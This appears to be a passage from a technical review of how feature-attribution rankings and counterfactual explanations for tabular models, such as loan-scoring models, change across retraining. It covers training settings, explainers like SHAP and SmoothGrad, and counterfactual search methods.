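Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer dataset. Two measures of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and 48% of the models ranked them in the less common order. Each seed also changed the train-test split, which inflates such figures. Of all 435 feature pairs, 37% were ranked in the less common order by more than 10% of the models. The share was 23% when only the training seed changed.

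Without row or column sampling, all 50 models were identical, as in Thackshanaramana's control experiment. When the researchers turned sampling off and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 of the 435 pairs still passed the 10% threshold.

They then surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with different seeds and 80% row and column sampling. They examined pairs of features with correlations above 0.5 in absolute value. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one pair had the less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

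The paper gives the survey's power, its chance of detecting an unstable pair, as 32% in one place and 60% in another because the two figures are for pairs with different true rates of the less common order. If that rate is 10%, the chance that the less common order appears in at least 3 of 20 models is 32%. If it is 15%, the chance is 60%.

Caraker and colleagues conclude from the low power that 68% is a conservative lower bound. But 68% could also be too high, because one pair passing the threshold is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing. If a dataset has 20 such pairs and they vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is 79%. This probably contributes to the high share among datasets with many features. The standard also doesn't account for feature importance, so a swap between two nearly useless columns counts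 as much as a swap between the two main predictors.

The survey shows that correlated features commonly change order in public datasets, but it doesn't show that the leading features change in 68% of them.

### From global rankings to one applicant

The discussion so far concerns global attributions, but a refused applicant receives a local one. The proof also holds for local attributions if $\varphi_j(f)$ is the size of feature $j$'s contribution to her prediction. But it then requires two models that rank the features differently for her, and two models that rank them differently globally may not do so for her.

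Caraker and colleagues argue that local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over applicants reduces the noise in an attribution without changing the gap between features. They are right about the noise, since the variance of an average can't exceed the average variance. But the gap differs from applicant to applicant, so they are wrong that averaging leaves it unchanged.

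The two-feature linear model provides a counterexample. Suppose one training run gives $a$ and $b$ weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the next gives them 0.4 and 0.6, reversing their global order. For an applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the marginal contributions change from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3, so $a$ still contributes more. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the order reverses for only about 59% of applicants. Local rankings are more stable than the global one here, so a test of global rankings could wrongly flag an individual explanation as unstable.

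Caraker and colleagues studied local explanations directly by training 25 XGBoost models in a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five income features correlated at 0.7. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal was not the same across all 25 models. This percentage is not the chance that two models give different main reasons, because an applicant may be counted even if only one model differs from the rest. The result is still a warning for lenders that use several measures of the same kind of income.

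### What the theorem adds

Logically, the theorem adds very little to its assumption that models rank features differently. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues call it "trivially impossible" for a constant ranking to agree with conflicting models. The theorem is useful mainly as a reminder that a forced order between two interchangeable features gives no information about the data, and that a tie would be more accurate. How often this matters and the size of the differences are empirical questions.

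The theorem also places no limit on explaining a single deployed model, because there is no second model whose ranking has to match. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. The conflict arises when someone retrains the model, compares several models or draws conclusions about borrowers in general.

This distinction affects what a lender can tell refused applicants. For a model with collinear income and debt-to-income columns, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over 25 models and telling applicants that the two features are jointly the main reasons for refusal. If the deployed model relied almost entirely on income, that notice would describe the 25 models correctly but misstate the reasons for the decision, contrary to the US rules. An auditor who wants to know whether a training procedure tends to rely on a proxy for ethnicity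 could instead be misled by the ranking from a single model, because it may depend on the seed.

The theorem also applies to conditional Shapley values when two features have equal effects and equivalent causal roles, since swapping the features still yields an equally accurate model with the opposite order. But the reversal can be much smaller than with marginal Shapley values. With weights of 0.6 on $a$ and 0.4 on $b$ and a correlation of 0.95, the global attribution of $a$ is 50% larger than that of $b$ using marginal values, but only about 4% larger using conditional values. Swapping the weights reverses the order in both cases.

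For an individual applicant, the order of the conditional values may not reverse. If an applicant has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 changes her marginal contributions from 0.60 and 0.36 to 0.40 and 0.54, so the main reason changes from $a$ to $b$. Her conditional contributions change only from 0.53 and 0.43 to 0.51 and 0.43, so the main reason is still $a$.

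Caraker and colleagues report no clear benefit from switching to "interventional" SHAP in their experiments. But that setting computes marginal values, and they caution that it does not exactly implement conditional ones, so the experiments can't show how conditional values behave. Their results for features with unequal effects also conflict. When the correlation is 0.9 and the two effects differ by 0.2, the less common order appears in 48% of models in one table and in none in another.

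## Training settings and input sensitivity in neural networks

Neural networks start from random weights that training may never erase, a source of chance differences that boosted trees lack. Settings such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights affect both how much of the starting weights remains and how strongly the trained network responds to small changes in its inputs. A setting that makes explanations less repeatable can also make the network less sensitive to those changes.

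### Traces of the starting weights

Suppose features $a$ and $b$ both equal the target in every row and have variance 1. A linear model's predictions then depend only on the sum of its two weights, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Training brings their sum to 1 and leaves the difference between them at its initial value.

| Starting weights | Final weights, no penalty | Final weights, small penalty |
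|---|---|---|
| 0.8, −0.6 | 1.2, −0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −0.6, 0.8 | −0.2, 1.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Without a penalty, both models fit the data perfectly, but $b$ raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. The data support neither direction, so the weight of −0.2 is a spurious sensitivity left over from initialisation.

*Weight decay* adds $\gamma$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each step also multiplies the difference between the weights by $1-2\eta\gamma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the steps). With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, the sum comes within 1% of its final value in ten steps, but the difference takes about 3,500 steps to halve. If a developer stops training as soon as the predictions look good, most of the difference will remain.

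Features that are merely collinear behave similarly. With a correlation of 0.95, no penalty and the same learning rate, each step removes 39% of the error in the sum but only 1% of the error in the difference. After 100 steps, 37% of the initial error in the difference remains.

Networks have many more such directions. Lin and colleagues cite work showing that the data do not fully determine a network's input gradients. According to that work, gradients become more robust if one keeps only their components along directions in which real rows vary. In the example above, $a$ and $b$ always vary together, so this correction turns both (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2) into (0.5, 0.5).

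Caraker and colleagues repeated their test on the breast cancer table with neural networks that had different starting weights. For 87% of feature pairs, more than 10% of the networks ranked the two features in the less common order. The share of such pairs for XGBoost was 37%, or 23% when only the training seed changed. Explainer noise accounts for little of the disagreement between networks. When they reran KernelSHAP on a fixed network, 11% of pairs exceeded the same 10% threshold with 50 background rows, and 4% did with 200.

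### A bound on how far explanations can move

The main direct study of training settings and tabular explanations is by Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*. They consider a lender that trains a network on a dataset $D_1$ and retrains it after the data have shifted slightly to $D_2$, and ask how much the input gradients change.

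They start with the network's parameters, which move from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. Let $d(D_1,D_2)$ be the average distance between the rows of the two datasets, after pairing the rows to make this average as small as possible. Let $L_x$ be the fastest rate at which the first network's loss changes with its inputs. Then

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{L_x\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C.$$

The shift in the data raises the first network's loss by at most $L_x\,d(D_1,D_2)$. Weight decay makes the loss rise by at least $\gamma r^2$ at a distance $r$ from the new minimum. So if the first network's loss on the new data is only slightly above the minimum, its parameters must be close to the new ones. The constant $C$ is small if the two networks reach similar losses. Quadrupling $\gamma$ halves the first term.

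The proof assumes that the loss includes weight decay, is roughly quadratic near the minimum and has a unique minimum that training always finds. Networks violate the last assumption, because swapping two hidden units gives different parameters but the same function. The bound therefore suits fine-tuning, which starts from $\theta_1$, better than training from new starting weights. The proof also assumes that the loss without weight decay has no downward curvature at the new minimum, which minimising the loss with weight decay does not guarantee.

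For the step from parameters to gradients, Meyer and colleagues analyse networks with one hidden layer:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_xf(x;\theta_2)-\nabla_xf(x;\theta_1)\|_2\le\bigl(\mathbb E\|\theta\|_2+\beta\,\mathbb E\,\varphi(\theta)\bigr)\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|_2.$$

The averages of $\|\theta\|_2$ and $\varphi(\theta)$ are taken along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. To get $\varphi(\theta)$, one multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. $\beta$ is the maximum curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear function between layers. The common ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$, has a kink at zero, so $\beta$ and the bound are infinite. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has a finite $\beta$.

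This step assumes independent, normally distributed features, which excludes the collinear features that cause many of the problems. Meyer and colleagues present the bounds as a qualitative guide, not numerical estimates. The bounds suggest that stronger weight decay and smoother activation functions should make explanations more stable.

### Retraining on three tables

Meyer and colleagues tested this on three tables, using networks with five layers of 50 units. The first table, based on World Health Organization (WHO) data, has 2,928 rows and 18 features and is used to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. The others are HELOC, with 9,871 loan applications and 23 features, and a version of the Adult income data with six features. For the WHO table, they trained one network on the years before 2012 and another on all years. For the other two, they added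 random noise to the training rows. Both networks in each pair had the same starting weights, so the experiments do not measure the effect of a new seed.

The table shows the WHO results. Its measures follow those of Brunet and colleagues. A match means the same top three features with the same signs, and a reversal means a sign change in any feature from either top three. Both softplus networks used a weight decay of 0.001. A lower $\beta$ means a smoother function.

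| Network | Mean gradient change | Gradients match | Gradient reversals | KernelSHAP matches | KernelSHAP reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no decay | 0.295 | 19% | 20% | 19% | 38% |
| ReLU, decay 0.001 | 0.150 | 18% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| ReLU, decay 0.01 | 0.003 | 30% | 5% | 29% | 13% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.102 | 29% | 6% | 23% | 23% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 0.076 | 39% | 3% | 28% | 14% |

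Average test accuracy was between 91% and 94% in every case. With the strongest weight decay, the gradient change was about a hundredth as large as without decay, but the measures in the other columns improved much less.

### Stable explanations or smaller gradients

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights, which tends to make its gradients smaller, and smaller gradients change less between training runs. If a penalty divided every gradient by 50, the change between two runs would also fall by a factor of 50, but the order of each applicant's reasons would change just as much as before. Rankings and signs do not depend on scale, so they are a fairer test of stability.

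By that test, weight decay helps, but much less than the gradient changes suggest. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the mean gradient change by a factor of 50, but the share of matching top-three lists rose only from 18% to 30%. The change in the parameters only fell by about half, from 3.50 to 1.79. The smoother softplus network had a gradient change 25 times that of the network with strong decay, yet its top-three gradients matched more often. Most of the fall in the gradient change is therefore probably due to the gradients themselves shrinking.

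The fall in reversals matters more. For KernelSHAP, reversals became less than half as common when weight decay rose from 0.001 to 0.01. A refused applicant would still often get a different list of reasons, but a feature would less often switch from counting against her to counting in her favour. This fits the earlier result for ridge regression, in which a penalty limits how far each weight can move.

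The drawback of this kind of stability is that every run may agree on an explanation that partly reflects the penalty, as in the earlier example of collinear features. A penalty can also make predictions less informative without lowering accuracy. If it pulls all predictions towards 50%, every yes-or-no decision can stay the same, but a lender would get poor estimates of risk.

Lin and colleagues found a similar benefit when the input changed slightly. On a wine quality dataset, Shapley values changed less when the network had stronger weight decay, however the researchers filled in absent features. Weight decay limits the size of each layer's weights, and the product of these sizes limits how fast the output can change. These results also measure the raw size of changes, so smaller Shapley values overall could explain part of the benefit.

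For conditional Shapley values, the bound adds a term for changes in the distribution of the absent features. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.95 and outputs between −1 and 1, this term adds about 4.4 to the network's maximum rate of change. Weight decay cannot reduce this term because it comes from the data.

### Why SmoothGrad barely changes

Results varied even more across explainers than across training settings. The next table compares explanations on HELOC before and after retraining on noisy rows, for ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001. Shared features are those that appear in both top fives with the same sign.

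| Method | Shared top-five features | Pairs without reversals | Same top five and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 55% | 71% | 1% |
| KernelSHAP | 70% | 79% | 9% |
| LIME | 66% | 16% | 7% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 94% | 90% |

Explainer noise may account for some of the disagreement seen with KernelSHAP and LIME, and Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's instability mainly to the number of samples. Input gradients involve no sampling, but their top five features, with their signs, matched in only 1% of cases, so retraining alone can change them substantially.

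Meyer and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad is stable because it averages gradients over a neighbourhood of noisy inputs. With enough samples, this average equals the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the original model's average output over that neighbourhood. Two training runs can produce models that differ in fine detail but are nearly the same once blurred.

Suppose one run produces $f_1 = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$ and the next produces $f_2 = x - 0.1\sin(20x)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.2, but at $x = 0$ the slopes are 3 and −1. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.2 gives a slope of 1.00 for both. If the sine terms are accidents of training, the smoothed slope summarizes what the data support better than either raw slope. But raising $x$ from 0 to 0.05 in the second model lowers the output by 0.034, although SmoothGrad's slope suggests a rise of 0.05.

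SmoothGrad's high agreement is therefore weak evidence that it describes the deployed model accurately. On the WHO table, its top-three lists matched in 91% or 92% of cases under every training setting, while those from plain gradients matched in 18% to 39%. Because SmoothGrad's agreement barely changes with the training setting, the method may be averaging away much of what distinguishes one trained network from another. With a wide enough neighbourhood, it would give nearly the same explanation for every applicant. Comparing explanations across applicants would reveal this, and measuring infidelity for realistic changes to a row would show how much the averaging reduces accuracy.

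Research on image models has not settled why explanations are noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) attributes the noise to noisy gradients but allows that its method may sharpen explanations for other reasons. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether such noise reflects real features of the model or the limits of the attribution method. Software computes a plain gradient exactly, so its fluctuations are part of the model's function, but it is less clear whether they matter for any change a person could make to the input.

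### Learning rate, batch size and training time

Meyer and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time on HELOC. By default, they used a learning rate of 0.2, batches of 128 rows and 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the original network all made the gradients less stable after retraining. When the original network trained for 60 epochs, the retrained network resembled it most after about 20 epochs and became less similar with further training.

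They relate these findings to a 2016 analysis of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on random batches. In that analysis, Hardt, Recht and Singer showed that the learning rate and the number of epochs affect the stability of the parameters the method finds.

A simple case shows why. Suppose two runs have the same starting weights and the same order of rows, but one row differs between their datasets. Let $G$ be the largest gradient that any single row can produce. If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, batches without the differing row can't push the runs further apart. The differing row appears once per epoch and makes up one part in $B$ of its batch, so after $E$ epochs

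$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|_2\le\frac{2\eta GE}{B}.$$

The bound grows with the learning rate and the number of epochs and shrinks as the batch size increases, which matches all three of Meyer and colleagues' results. But neural networks do not have convex losses, and adding noise to a table changes every row, so the formula gives only intuition.

The two networks in these experiments start from the same weights, so their explanations agree perfectly before training. Anything that keeps the networks near their starting point, including too little training, will therefore look stabilising, which limits what the experiments can show. If the starting weights differ, stopping early can preserve the initial disagreement, as in the example with two collinear features. Meyer and colleagues' results do not justify training for fewer epochs if a lender uses a new seed each time.

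They also recommend fine-tuning the old network rather than training a new one, where possible. On the WHO table with a weight decay of 0.001, fine-tuning more than halved the change in the parameters compared with retraining (1.53 against 3.50), but reduced the change in the gradients only from 0.150 to 0.122. Fine-tuning also preserves any spurious sensitivity that the old network had.

In preliminary tests on HELOC, random forests generally had more stable explanations than single trees. Stronger regularisation made XGBoost's SHAP values more stable, but its effect on LIME was erratic.

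Later work has extended the question to other models and to other explanations, such as counterfactuals in *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024). In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) asked whether old explanations still describe a new model. Ozechi used isolation forests, which split the data at random to find unusual rows, to detect payment fraud. The distribution of most features shifted over time, but their relationship to fraud did not detectably change.

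Ozechi replaced the five features that an explanation ranked highest with their medians and recorded how much the retrained model's score changed. Explanations from the old model still identified features that affected the new model's score, but less well than new explanations did. This gap did not keep growing as the data drifted. Retraining itself may have caused part of the gap, since each new forest also uses new random splits.

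### Large steps and smoother functions

The results on learning rate and batch size suggest that large, noisy steps make separate runs differ more. They don't show that these steps make each network more sensitive to its inputs, and there are theoretical reasons to expect them to make it less sensitive.

A large learning rate prevents training from settling in sharp minima. Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12hw^2$, where $w$ is a weight's distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training leaves the minimum. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most 20 for a learning rate of 0.1, or at most 4 for a learning rate of 0.5. Random batches make the condition stricter.

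*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) links a network's sensitivity to its weights with its sensitivity to its inputs, using the fact that the first layer multiplies the two together. If $f = F(wx)$, the slope with respect to the input is $wF'(wx)$ and the slope with respect to the weight is $xF'(wx)$. A function that responds weakly to its weight therefore also responds weakly to its input, unless $w$ is large or $x$ is close to zero.

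At a minimum that fits every training row exactly, the curvature of the squared-error loss depends only on the slopes with respect to the weights. For a network with $p$ parameters and first-layer weights $W_1$, Ma and Ying's results imply

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|_2^2}\le\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\min_i\|x_i\|_2}\sqrt{\frac{2p}{\eta}}.$$

Making the learning rate four times as large halves the bound. The batch size does not appear in this bound, but smaller batches also tighten the bounds on higher powers of the slopes. The bound is very loose, since its last factor is already 447 with 10,000 parameters and a learning rate of 0.1.

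In Ma and Ying's experiments on images of clothing and everyday objects, networks trained with larger steps and smaller batches tended to have smaller input gradients. They did not test tables, where two of the theory's conditions are harder to meet. First, the network must fit the outcomes exactly, which rarely happens with noisy outcomes such as loan defaults. Meyer and colleagues' networks had an accuracy of only about 75% on HELOC. Second, the input vector must not be close to zero. When the columns are standardised, an applicant who is average in every respect has an input vector close to zero, which makes the bound useless.

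### Large steps and shortcuts

Large learning rates may also affect which features a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data with a simple shortcut and a more complex feature that always gave the right answer. Networks trained at higher learning rates generally relied less on the shortcut and were more accurate on test data where it no longer worked, up to the point where training broke down.

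Nearly all of their datasets consist of images, but one resembles a table. Each row contains a long and a short string of zeros and ones. The label depends on whether the long string has an odd number of ones. Applying the same rule to the short string gives the correct label in 90% of training rows but only half of test rows. With a higher learning rate, networks did better on the test rows, and integrated gradients assigned more importance to the long string.

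Barsbey and colleagues suggest that a network learns the shortcut first and therefore gets the exceptions wrong. Large training steps quickly make its predictions more confident, and confident mistakes add more to the loss. Suppose 10% of rows are exceptions and the network uses only the shortcut. If it predicts log-odds of 1 for the shortcut's answer, the exceptions account for 32% of the total loss, compared with 99% at log-odds of 5. Training then concentrates on the exceptions, which the network can get right only by using the more complex feature. Across their image datasets, the share of the loss due to exceptions strongly predicted test accuracy.

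This mechanism works only if the training data contains exceptions. If the lender's staff called every borrower who later defaulted and nobody else, relying on the collection-calls column would cause no errors in training. The mechanism also works best when another feature explains the exceptions. In credit data, many confident mistakes are about people who defaulted because of bad luck, and concentrating on them could make the network fit noise. The benefit Barsbey and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to such tables.

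### More variation between runs with less sensitivity in each

Meyer and colleagues compare the gradients of two networks, whereas Ma and Ying bound the size of the gradients in one, so their results do not contradict each other. Large, noisy steps can keep training out of sharp minima while making it more random which of many flatter minima a run reaches.

For example, suppose that small steps give feature $b$ an average weight of 1.0 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that large steps give it an average weight of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The root-mean-square weight falls from 1.0 to 0.36, so the typical network is much less sensitive to $b$, but the weight varies twice as much between runs. If the weights are normally distributed, about 7% of runs with large steps give $b$ a negative weight, compared with almost none of the runs with small steps. Applicants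 would therefore see more reversals, even though the typical network depends less on $b$.

The evidence therefore does not support the claim that less stable training makes spurious sensitivities larger, at least when the instability comes from large steps. The image results suggest the opposite. To settle the question for tabular data, researchers would need to train networks to the same loss with different learning rates and starting weights, then measure the size of their gradients and how often the signs and rankings agree.

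### Adversarial training

Adversarial training reduces input sensitivity directly. At each step, it searches for the small change to each training row that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed rows. *SAM* (2020) found that image classifiers resistant to such changes gave more consistent explanations when the explainer's random seed varied.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tested how adversarial training affects gradient explanations on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the explanations more robust to input noise and concentrated them on fewer pixels. But it worsened their relative output stability, which is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the output. The table shows the results for plain gradients. Higher concentration means that fewer pixels receive most of the attribution, and a lower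 output stability score is better.

| Images | Accuracy, normal to adversarial | Concentration | Output stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 89.9% to 79.9% | 0.54 to 0.74 | 11.03 to 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% to 80.5% | 0.49 to 0.68 | 2.33 to 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% to 70.8% | 0.51 to 0.53 | 2.74 to 2.88 |

Bhusal and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a real trade-off, but the scores could also rise because of how the measure is calculated. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output, and adversarial training is meant to make the output change less. If the change in the explanation falls from 0.10 to 0.06 while the change in the output falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the ratio rises from 2 to 3, although both have become more stable. The loss of accuracy is a clearer drawback, since a lender could hardly treat a network that is 10 or 25 percentage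 points less accurate as an equally good alternative.

Adding a filter that blurs the network's internal image maps recovered part of the output stability. On average, 65 graduate students rated their trust in explanations from the filtered networks at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.0 for normally trained networks. Such ratings measure plausibility more than faithfulness. The filter also averages neighbouring pixels, which makes no sense for a table whose columns could be in any order. Bhusal and colleagues did not test SHAP or LIME.

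Weight decay and adversarial training both reduce sensitivity without regard to whether a feature deserves it. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, criticise weight decay for this reason, since it also makes it harder to learn from useful features. They ask people to mark the irrelevant features of each training example and penalise only the network's sensitivity to those:

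$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\|m\odot\nabla_xf(x+m\odot\xi)\|_2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The maximum makes the network insensitive to the irrelevant features throughout a neighbourhood of the row, not just at the row itself. On image and text data, the method made about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods of this kind.

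With tabular data, a lender can delete a column that is irrelevant for every applicant. The penalty could still help when a column is relevant for only some applicants. For instance, years in business should affect a self-employed applicant's score, but a default value in that column should not affect an employee's score.

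## Counterfactual explanations after retraining

An attribution shows a refused loan applicant how each feature contributed to her score, while a counterfactual shows what would have to change for the lender to approve her. Making those changes can take months, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. She might never notice that the new model would have produced a different attribution, but she will notice if she makes the changes and the lender refuses her again.

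### The search for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. For a model $f$, a row $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they look for the row $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The squared term penalises missing the desired output, and $d$ penalises moving far from the original row. In practice, software solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time until the output is close enough to $y'$. The distance they suggest is

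$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median. Dividing by it puts income and age on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute changes tends to give solutions that change only a few features.

A counterfactual $x'$ is *valid* if the model gives the desired decision for it, and its *proximity* is how close it is to $x$. It is *plausible* if it resembles real rows, especially those with the desired outcome, and *actionable* if the person could make the change. The objective covers only validity and proximity, so the counterfactuals it produces can be implausible or impossible to act on. Wachter and colleagues show this using a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for the smallest change, measured by plain squared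 distance, that would give a student an average predicted grade. For one student, the search changed race, which the data code as 0 or 1, from 1 to −0.3.

### How a correct counterfactual can mislead

A valid counterfactual is faithful by construction in that it correctly states the model's output for a single row, which anyone with access to the model can check by entering that row. It describes little else about the model. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depends on race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

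The two equally accurate models from the earlier example of collinear features show how a valid counterfactual can be bad advice. Features $a$ and $b$ are again standardised, with a correlation of 0.95, and approval requires a score of at least 0. The applicant has $a = b = -1$.

| Change | Score with weights 1.1, −0.1 | Score with weights −0.1, 1.1 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 |
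| Raise $a$ by 0.91 | 0.00 | −1.09 | 0.91 |
| Raise both by 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the lender uses the first model, the nearest counterfactual is to raise $a$ by 0.91, and the model would approve her after that change. If retraining then produces the second model, the same change slightly lowers her score. Raising both features by 1 would get her approved by either model, but the total change is more than twice as large.

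Changing $a$ alone would also make her an unusual applicant. The difference $a - b$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}$, or 0.32, so a gap of 0.91 is about 2.9 standard deviations. If the features are normally distributed, about 0.4% of applicants have a gap that large in either direction. A model's accuracy on ordinary rows is therefore weak evidence of how it scores such applicants.

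Searches on real data also produce strange advice. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) describes a refused applicant who had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. One method's counterfactual cut the 30-to-59-day delays to two but raised the 60-to-89-day delays from zero to two. The paper's own method, which looks for counterfactuals near real data, set all the late payments to zero. That is more plausible, but the applicant can't undo past late payments.

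Even sensible advice can fail because an action that changes one feature may also change others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that uses income and length of employment. Suppose the model adds income in thousands of dollars to twice the number of years in the current job and requires a score of at least 50. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 46, so the counterfactual explanation is that she would qualify if she earned $4,000 more. If she takes a new job that pays $5,000 more, her years in the job reset to zero and her score drops to 45, but she would reach 50 by staying another year and getting a $2,000 raise.

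### Counterfactuals cut off from real examples

Some counterfactuals lie in small, isolated regions where the model predicts the desired class without any correctly classified training row of that class to support it. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls these counterfactuals unjustified. A counterfactual is *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training row of the same class without crossing a decision boundary.

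Laugel and colleagues looked for such pockets by drawing a ball around each test row that reached the nearest correctly classified training row of the other class. They sampled points throughout the ball, kept those the model assigned to the other class, and linked neighbouring points into chains. If a chain didn't reach a training row, they searched further out before calling its points unjustified. Across four datasets, with random forests and one support vector machine, 29% to 81% of test rows had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The 81% was for data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

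Search methods returned unjustified counterfactuals less often than one might expect from these figures. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods on the riskiest rows, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the returned counterfactuals were justified. The lowest share, 63%, was on a small dataset of iris flowers.

A justified counterfactual may not survive retraining. Logistic regression has no isolated pockets of approved rows, because all the rows it approves lie on the same side of a single boundary. Raising $a$ by 0.91 therefore counts as justified in the loan example, even though hardly any real applicants have the resulting values and the other model would still refuse the applicant.

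### How often retraining invalidates a counterfactual

Pawelczyk and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one model and checked them on others whose error rates could differ by up to five percentage points, which is a loose standard for equal accuracy. They tested linear models and random forests on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. In almost every comparison, counterfactuals near real data stayed valid more often than those nearest the original input, but they required larger changes.

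Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured the failures more systematically in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*. They trained a neural network on each of six tabular datasets, computed counterfactuals for it, and trained 100 more networks with new seeds. The table below shows how often the counterfactuals failed on the new networks for three credit datasets, with their average distance from the original row in brackets.

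| Search method | German Credit | HELOC | Taiwanese credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change | 56% (1.33) | 43% (0.24) | 78% (1.56) |
| Search near real data | 35% (7.15) | 15% (1.35) | 20% (4.24) |
| Smallest total change, then Stable Neighbor Search | 7% (3.40) | 0% (1.71) | 4% (3.50) |

When Black and colleagues kept the same starting weights but removed a single training row, 30% to 41% of the smallest-change counterfactuals failed on these three tables. On a table of seizure recordings, 94% of one method's counterfactuals failed, whether the researchers changed the seed or removed a row.

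Stable Neighbor Search, their remedy, starts from an existing counterfactual and looks within a fixed distance of it for the row $x'$ that maximises

$$\int_0^1\sigma(tx')\,dt,$$

where $\sigma$ is the network's predicted probability of the desired class. The integral is the average prediction along the straight line from the all-zero row to $x'$, and the software approximates it with ten points. A high value favours rows where the network is confident and its output doesn't change abruptly along the line. Black and colleagues justify this with a bound on how much a network's average gradients can change when someone retrains only its last layer. The bound does not directly limit how often counterfactuals fail, so the experiments are the main evidence for the method.

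When features are collinear, one model's confidence can be a poor indicator of whether a counterfactual will hold after retraining. In the loan example, the integral rises with the first model's score, so the search would raise $a$ further and lower $b$ slightly. Moving one unit in that direction raises the first model's score from 0 to 1.10 but lowers the second's from −1.09 to −1.29. The method's success on real tables suggests that retrained networks seldom differed this severely on the rows it chose.

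The durable counterfactuals in the table are two to seven times as far from the applicant as the smallest changes. Yet across the five methods that Black and colleagues compared, distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates on any dataset. Moving further past a linear model's single boundary makes a counterfactual safer, but a neural network can have several boundaries, and someone who moves away from one may approach another. Durability seems to require some extra distance in a direction that doesn't lead towards another boundary.

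### Different kinds of retraining

Researchers have since proposed many methods for finding durable counterfactuals, usually testing each on the kind of model change it was designed for. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared six of these methods and two simpler ones on the same changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four tables. They then made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including new seeds, resampled rows, different architectures and small random changes to the weights.

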